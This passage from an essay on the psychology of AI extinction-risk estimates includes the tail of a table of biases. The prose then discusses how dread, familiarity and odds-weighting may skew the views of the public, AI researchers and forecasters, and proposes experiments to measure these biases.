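| Loyalty to an early view | An opinion older than the evidence | Yes, for long-standing worriers and sceptics | Belief | Either |
| Illusion of control and optimism | A personal part in the outcome | Yes, for developers | Belief | Down |
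| Liking for the familiar | Frequent, harmless contact | Yes, for developers and regular users | Belief | Down |
| Probability neglect | A vivid outcome with accepted odds | Only for people who find extinction by AI vivid | Decision weight | Up if the risk is small, down if it is large |
| Overweighting of small chances | Stated odds below about 38 per cent | Yes, for someone who accepts a figure such as 5 per cent | Decision weight | Up |
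| Threshold of concern | Odds below a personal cut-off | Yes, for people who think the risk tiny | Decision weight | Down |
| Insensitivity to the size of a harm | Numbers too large to picture | Yes | Value | Mostly down |
| Infinite badness | Treating extinction as an infinite loss | Only for a few people | Value | Up |

The fright factors apply most to the public, because most people know AI from the news and have no say in how companies build it. Even so, the public does not simply equate losing control of AI with extinction. SmarterArticles reports that in the YouGov survey of October 2025, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI likely to escape human control, ten points more than thought it likely to destroy humanity, so at least a tenth thought the first likely but not the second. Surveys have also found more worry about present harms than about extinction, which we would not expect if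 dread alone determined how much people worried.

Hammitt's explanation works least well for AI researchers. Coxon and Hubinger worked on these systems every day, so AI was more familiar to them than to almost anyone else, which should have made them calmer. The charge that researchers accepted a story early is more plausible for those who came from the circles Korman describes. It fits Hinton less well, since he helped invent the technology and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. Researchers are also the group Critch's list applies to, so their biases could easily cancel out or leave them too confident.

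Forecasters have less at stake in AI, and the best of them have good records on questions that resolve soon. They are most likely to err when estimating very small probabilities, where the format of a question can change the answer a great deal. They may also choose the wrong cases for comparison. A forecaster who habitually starts from how often something has happened before will start near zero for extinction, which may be a mistake.

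Neither Keynes nor Wiggins tries to measure the net effect of these biases. Keynes says she cannot tell whether the optimists or the pessimists are right. Counting the rows of the table would not help, because one strong bias can outweigh five weak ones and several of the listed biases change direction depending on how large the risk really is.

Researchers could measure some of the biases separately without knowing the true risk. For example, they could give two random groups the same facts about AI, frighten one group with a film about something unrelated, and compare the probabilities each group states. Any difference would be an effect of fear. Similar experiments on familiarity, control and question format, with developers as well as the public, would show how far each factor moves people's estimates. But if two question formats produced very different answers, the experiment would show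 only that at least one answer was distorted, and someone would have to know about AI to tell which.
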